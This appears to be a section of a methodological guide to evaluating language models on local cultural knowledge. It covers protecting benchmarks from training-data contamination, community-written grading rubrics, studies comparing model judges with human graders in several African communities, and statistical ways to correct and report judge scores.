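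### Keeping items out of training data

Companies train models on text from the web, so a published test can end up in the next model's training data. That model may then repeat the answer key without being able to handle a new situation. Uzor and colleagues wrote new questions from community sources, which makes this less likely for the models they tested, but proverbs and well-known customs may already be online. Uzor and colleagues also plan to release the whole benchmark, so later models may be trained on it. MBZUAI says Afri-MCQA is for evaluating models, not training them, but this doesn't prevent web crawlers from copying it.

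A builder can publish the survey method, the scoring rules and a random half of the items, and keep the rest private. The two halves should be about equally hard, so a much higher score on the public half suggests that a model was trained on it. With 100 items in each half, the 20-point difference between scores of 90% and 70% would be well outside the margin of error of about 11 points, but a 5-point difference could be due to chance.

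Changing details also helps. The builder can keep the custom but write a new scene in which a neighbour offers soup for the second time, then check with a few community members that the expected answer still holds. A model that has memorised "I have just eaten" may also give that answer at the third offer, when that reply would seem unfriendly.

Testing a model over the internet sends every item, including the private ones, to the company that runs the model, so the builder should choose a service whose terms rule out training on the messages. Outside researchers also need some way to check the private half. A university or community organisation could hold it and test new models on request, which would let others verify a score without the questions being posted online.

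## Grading the model's answers

A multiple-choice answer needs no interpretation, but a grader has to decide whether a paragraph of advice to a hungry guest fits the community's standard. Community members can grade the replies, or a language model can grade them using either a rubric (a list of criteria written by experts or community members) or only general instructions.

Suppose the builder in the invented community has 40 items and collects ten replies to each item from each of four models, for 1,600 replies. If three people each grade every reply and spend two minutes on each one, the grading takes 160 hours in total.

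| Who grades | Main cost | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|
| Community members | 160 hours of paid work | Graders differ in strictness, get tired or hold views that few others share |
| A model with a local rubric | Writing the rubric and checking the model against people | The model misjudges criteria that need local knowledge and overlooks faults the rubric doesn't list |
| A model alone | Fees for running the model | The model applies outsiders' assumptions, and its scores may all be too high or too low |

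A mixed design, in which people grade 50 replies from each model and a model judge grades every reply, needs only 20 hours of human work. How well it works depends on how closely the judge's grades match the human ones. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine national governments and the European Union), recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to focus on qualities that are easy for machines to score. For example, a model judge can easily tell whether a reply mentions refusing the stew, but may not notice that the suggested words would sound cold.

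Few studies have used model judges to evaluate output in small languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched a large archive of language-technology papers and found 650 that mentioned model judges. Only 33 used them to evaluate output in multilingual settings or in languages with little data, and most of those relied on a single judge.

### Rubrics from local people and experts

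Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, wrote rubrics with 27 people: ten blind or partially sighted people in Britain, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. In hour-long workshops, participants looked at pictures of objects from their own culture, or heard them described, and explained what was right or wrong in each picture. The researchers turned the points they shared into yes-or-no criteria, and a picture had to meet all of them to pass. For example, a guide cane had to have white sections and could not be a wooden walking stick.

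The researchers also had GPT-4o write rubrics for the same objects. Its rubric for a braille notetaker, a device that blind people use to read and write by touch, required a display for visual feedback, but its rubric for a Kerala saree was much closer to the community's. A builder can therefore show community members a model's draft rubric, but should write a new one with them if they find serious mistakes.

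GPT-4o then applied the community rubrics to 50 new pictures of each of six objects and reached the same verdict as a researcher on 78% to 88% of them. Most of the pictures were bad, so a judge that rejected every picture would have agreed with the researcher at least as often for five of the six objects. No picture of a Kerala racing boat met the criteria, but GPT-4o passed 17% of them. Its agreement with the researcher also varied by criterion, from 98% on whether a cane was white to 39% on whether braille dots formed a valid character. Newer models may do better, but a builder can use the same comparison to find criteria that people need to check.

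The participants disagreed on a third of the workshop pictures, and the researchers left out the most disputed criteria. Leaving these out makes grading simpler, but Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that it can favour dominant views.

#### IndQA

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a much larger test built on expert rubrics. It has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, covering ten subjects such as food, law, religion and everyday life. The 261 Indian experts who created it include journalists, linguists, a Tamil poet and a chess grandmaster. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer, an English translation and criteria for what a good answer should include or avoid. Other experts reviewed the material. More important criteria are worth more points, and a model checks which ones a reply meets. The score is the share of available points the reply earns.

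A rubric of this kind for the stew message might be:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Advises declining the first offer in a way that invites another | 5 |
| Does not advise refusing a third time | 3 |
| Suggests words the guest can use | 2 |
| Mentions that some families don't mind if a guest accepts at once | 2 |

A reply that tells the guest to say "Yes, please" because some families don't mind would miss the essential first criterion but could meet the other three. It would then earn 7 of 12 points for advice that could embarrass the guest. The builder can prevent this by giving no points to any reply that misses the essential criterion.

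OpenAI cautions that IndQA cannot rank languages, because each language has different questions. The company kept only questions that most of its strongest models at the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) had failed. This leaves room for scores to improve but may put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against other companies'. Because the questions are harder than a typical set, the score doesn't show how often a model would answer ordinary questions well. The announcement gives no figure for how often the model grader agreed with the experts.

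A small community may not have hundreds of experts who write both the local language and English, enough other experts to review their work, or a model that reads the language well enough to grade answers in it. It may also have too few questions to discard any. If the builder has 40 survey findings and models already handle half of them, OpenAI's filter would leave only 20 items. Keeping all 40 and reporting the harder ones separately would preserve more evidence. Experts cannot replace a survey, since a poet may know the history of a custom but not how many adults still follow it.

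### How people in five African communities graded stories

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) compared model judges with culture representatives, people recruited for their lived experience of a community and knowledge of its language. The study covered the Hausa of northern Nigeria, the Kikuyu and Luo of Kenya, the AmaXhosa of South Africa and the Xichangana community in Mozambique.

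Seven language models wrote stories about managing type 2 diabetes through diet and exercise. The researchers chose this subject because food, exercise and household routines depend on culture. Each of the 199 stories had four short first-person paragraphs, with a picture for each. The stories for the Xichangana community were in Portuguese, and the rest were in English.

The 19 representatives practised on 20 stories for a week and discussed their disagreements. Each then graded about 40 stories from their own community, without having to agree with the others. They highlighted the words and parts of pictures that influenced them, marked whether each was connected to their community, and scored the whole story from 0 to 100. This produced 18,805 annotations. They then met in 15 focus groups, three for each community, to discuss stories they had agreed on, stories they had disagreed on, and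 the best and worst examples.

Ochieng and colleagues sorted the details that mattered into five categories:

- **Referential:** names, foods, places and objects.
- **Procedural:** how people do things, such as preparing a meal, exercising or seeking care.
- **Contextual:** whether a detail suits the occasion, time and purpose.
- **Socio-geographic:** local conditions, such as homes, markets, roads and clinics.
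- **Linguistic register:** dialect, tone, forms of address and switching between languages.

They also identified eight ways in which stories went wrong. The examples come from the study unless marked as invented.

| Kind of misalignment | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | A detail from another community replaces the right one | Sadza, a Zimbabwean food, appeared in Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa stories |
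| Norm violation | Someone breaks a local rule of conduct | A person wore a hat to a hospital appointment, which a Xichangana participant considered disrespectful |
| Omission | Nothing is clearly wrong, but local detail is missing | An AmaXhosa participant said that anyone from any culture could have told the story |
| Forced insertion | A correct detail has no real place in the story | A Kikuyu name appeared among details from other cultures |
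| Register conflation | The dialect, tone or form of address is wrong | The Portuguese in Mozambican stories used a verb form typical of Brazil |
| Cross-modal inconsistency | The text and picture conflict | A family cooks in a village, but the picture shows a city restaurant (invented) |
| Stereotyping | The same narrow image stands for everyone | Every character lives in a thatched hut (invented) |
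| Hallucination | The model makes up a practice or gives it the wrong meaning | A story described *umxhentso*, a traditional dance, as a food |

A builder can use most of these as labels when grading advice. For example, telling a guest to use a neighbouring people's polite phrase is substitution, and telling the guest to refuse all three offers is a norm violation. The labels show what a model needs to improve, which a score alone does not.

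Counting local details would be a poor way to grade. The representatives marked 86% of the highlighted text and 74% of the highlighted parts of pictures as connected to their community. For the Xichangana stories, they marked 72% of the highlighted text as connected, but the average story scored only 24.5 out of 100.

#### How the judges compared

Five newer models, none of which had written the stories, then scored the same stories on the same 0–100 scale. These judges were Kimi-K2.6, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Qwen-3.5. Each judge scored each story three times, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

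In the table, agreement between people is an intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if they all gave each story the same score. The last two columns show the range across the five judges.

| Community | People grading | Agreement between people | People's average score | Judges' correlation with people | Judges' average minus people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 6 | 0.63 | 65.6 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
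| Hausa | 3 | 0.81 | 57.4 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 0.60 | 76.2 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 0.33 | 24.5 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
| AmaXhosa | 2 | 0.63 | 62.8 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

The judges did well for the Luo and Hausa stories. For AmaXhosa, no correlation remained significant after the researchers corrected for 25 comparisons. For Xichangana, the judges' scores were about 35 to 45 points too high, so stories that people considered weak received scores in the 60s.

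The low correlation with the AmaXhosa scores is partly due to having only two graders, because averages from two people are noisy. The reliability of the averaged scores was 0.77, so even a perfect judge could expect a correlation of only about √0.77, or 0.88. The best judge reached 0.40, so this noise leaves most of the gap unexplained.

Agreement between the Xichangana graders, measured by intraclass correlation, was low. But they gave nearly all the stories low scores, and this correlation falls when the items being graded differ little. Their scores are therefore better evidence that the stories were poor than of which story was worst.

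The judges' consistency did not mean they were accurate. The researchers measured how much highlighted text overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. Three runs of the judging process overlapped with one another at 0.78, while pairs of people overlapped at 0.42. The judges' highlights overlapped with people's at only 0.22, even counting partial matches.

The study used only stories about diabetes. No representative was older than 44, so it provides no evidence about how older people would grade. The judges received no examples of how each community scored, and might do better with them.

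### When a judge ranks well but passes too much

Two sets of scores can correlate highly even when one is higher on average, as with survey answers borrowed from a neighbouring country. Suppose six replies to the stew message receive these scores, and a reply needs 60 to pass.

| Advice in the reply | People | Judge | Judge minus 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept at once | 10 | 58 | 28 |
| Refuse every offer | 25 | 66 | 36 |
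| Ask for a small plate | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Refuse, with no mention of a second offer | 50 | 78 | 48 |
| Say "I have just eaten" and wait for another offer | 75 | 92 | 62 |
| The same, and mention that some families don't mind | 90 | 96 | 66 |

The judge ranks all six replies in the same order as people do, but it passes five of them and people pass only two. Its average score is 76.7 and theirs is 46.7, so it scores 30 points higher on average. Subtracting 30 from each of its scores makes its average match theirs and leaves the same two replies passing.

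Even after this correction, the judge's scores cover a narrower range than people's, running from 28 to 66 rather than from 10 to 90. If the pass mark were 70, people would pass two replies and the judge would pass none. The builder should therefore check the offset separately for good and bad replies.

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found shifts like this in real judges by having models score the same content in 23 languages. Average scores differed by about half a point on a five-point scale, and content in languages with less text online tended to score higher. Some judges chose the better of two replies more than 90% of the time in every language, but when the pass mark was the same for all of them, the share of replies these judges accepted differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. The study included languages such as Hindi and Hebrew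 but few very small ones, so the size of the shift for K'iche' or Akan is unknown.

Model judges can also rank badly, and the qualities they misjudge vary by language. The model that graded Uzor and colleagues' Igbo answers was reliable on language but not on accuracy. For Bashkir, a language of Russia, *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) found no significant correlation between the judges' ratings and native speakers' ratings, even on language quality (0.16). The judges rated an old GPT-2 model slightly above a newer Russian one, but native speakers strongly preferred the newer model.

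### Checking and correcting a judge

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a procedure for combining human and model grades. A builder can adapt it as follows:

1. Choose a judge that is not one of the models being tested, and improve its instructions using practice replies only. Adjusting the instructions after seeing the final sample would make the judge look more accurate than it is.
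2. Draw a random sample of replies from each model being tested. Arawjo recommends at least 30 and treats 15 as the minimum.
3. Have at least three community members grade each sampled reply without seeing the judge's score or the name of the model.
4. Measure rank agreement with a rank correlation (Spearman's) between the judge's scores and people's average scores.
5. Measure the offset by subtracting people's average score from the judge's average for the same replies.
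6. Correct the judge's scores if the ranking is good enough. Otherwise, reject the judge and use only the human grades.
7. Repeat the check for each community and language.

For the fourth step, Arawjo recommends squaring the correlation. The judge is worth using if the result is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63), but adds too little if the result is below 0.2 (a correlation of about 0.45). Under these thresholds, given the correlations in the five African communities, all five judges would be good enough for Luo and Hausa, only one for Kikuyu, and none for Xichangana or AmaXhosa.

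The simplest correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes, is:

corrected average = judge's average for all replies − average of (judge's score − people's score) in the sample

Suppose a judge gives one model's 400 replies an average score of 76. In a random sample of 50 of those replies, the judge's average is 75 and the average from human graders is 46, so the offset is 29. The corrected average for all 400 replies is 76 − 29, or 47.

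A refined version gives a weak judge less weight. Its benefit depends on the number of human grades, n, the total number of replies, N, and the squared correlation, ρ²:

equivalent number of human grades = n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

With 50 human grades, 400 replies and a squared correlation of 0.5, the combined evidence is worth about 89 human grades. With a squared correlation of 0.2, it is worth only about 61, so grading 11 more replies by hand would be simpler.

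A judge's scores need correcting even when they agree closely with people's ratings. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, the risk of finding a difference that wasn't real was often highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. For example, a judge that slightly but consistently favours long replies can agree closely with people and still make a wordy model look better than a concise one.

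Because of the same bias, the builder needs a sample of replies from every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction based on one model's replies can fail for another's, and that small samples can make any correction unstable. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) calls for checking both the judge and its instructions in each language, so a judge that does well in English still has to pass the test in the local language before grading replies in it.

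### Reporting the result

A published score needs a margin of error, but common methods often get this wrong. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, notes that benchmark reports can confuse different kinds of performance and misstate uncertainty. For example, a model's average score on 40 particular items is not the same as its likely success across all similar situations. The margin has to account for the number of items, the sample of human grades and the correction.

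The builder should report how many human graders there were, how they were recruited, and how closely they agreed before discussing their grades. Low agreement can mean that the instructions were unclear, that the community has two customs, or that the replies were too similar to rank. Publishing the individual grades, if the graders consent, lets readers check which explanation fits. If a model judge contributed to the score, readers also need its exact version and instructions, its rank agreement and offset, and the correction method.

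Separate scores for meals, greetings, emotions and other domains show failures that an average hides. A model that scores 80 on meals and 30 on condolences averages 55 if the domains count equally, but a grieving user needs to know the condolences score. Scores for domains with few items are less certain. In the earlier example of repeated answers, 40 items with ten answers each gave a margin of 7 percentage points. The same formula gives 15 points for a domain with ten items.

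A good score does not show that everyone in the community would approve of the advice, that the model does well on untested subjects, or that users benefit. Ochieng and colleagues did not test whether culturally suitable stories helped people understand or manage diabetes, and they warn that cultural fit is not evidence that health advice is correct or safe. Scores from different communities are not directly comparable, because the items and graders differ.

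For the invented community, the builder could report that three adults from the highland districts graded a random sample of a model's advice on meals and visits, a corrected judge graded the rest, and the advice averaged 47 out of 100, with a margin of 7 points. This score would not mean that the model understands 47% of highland culture.
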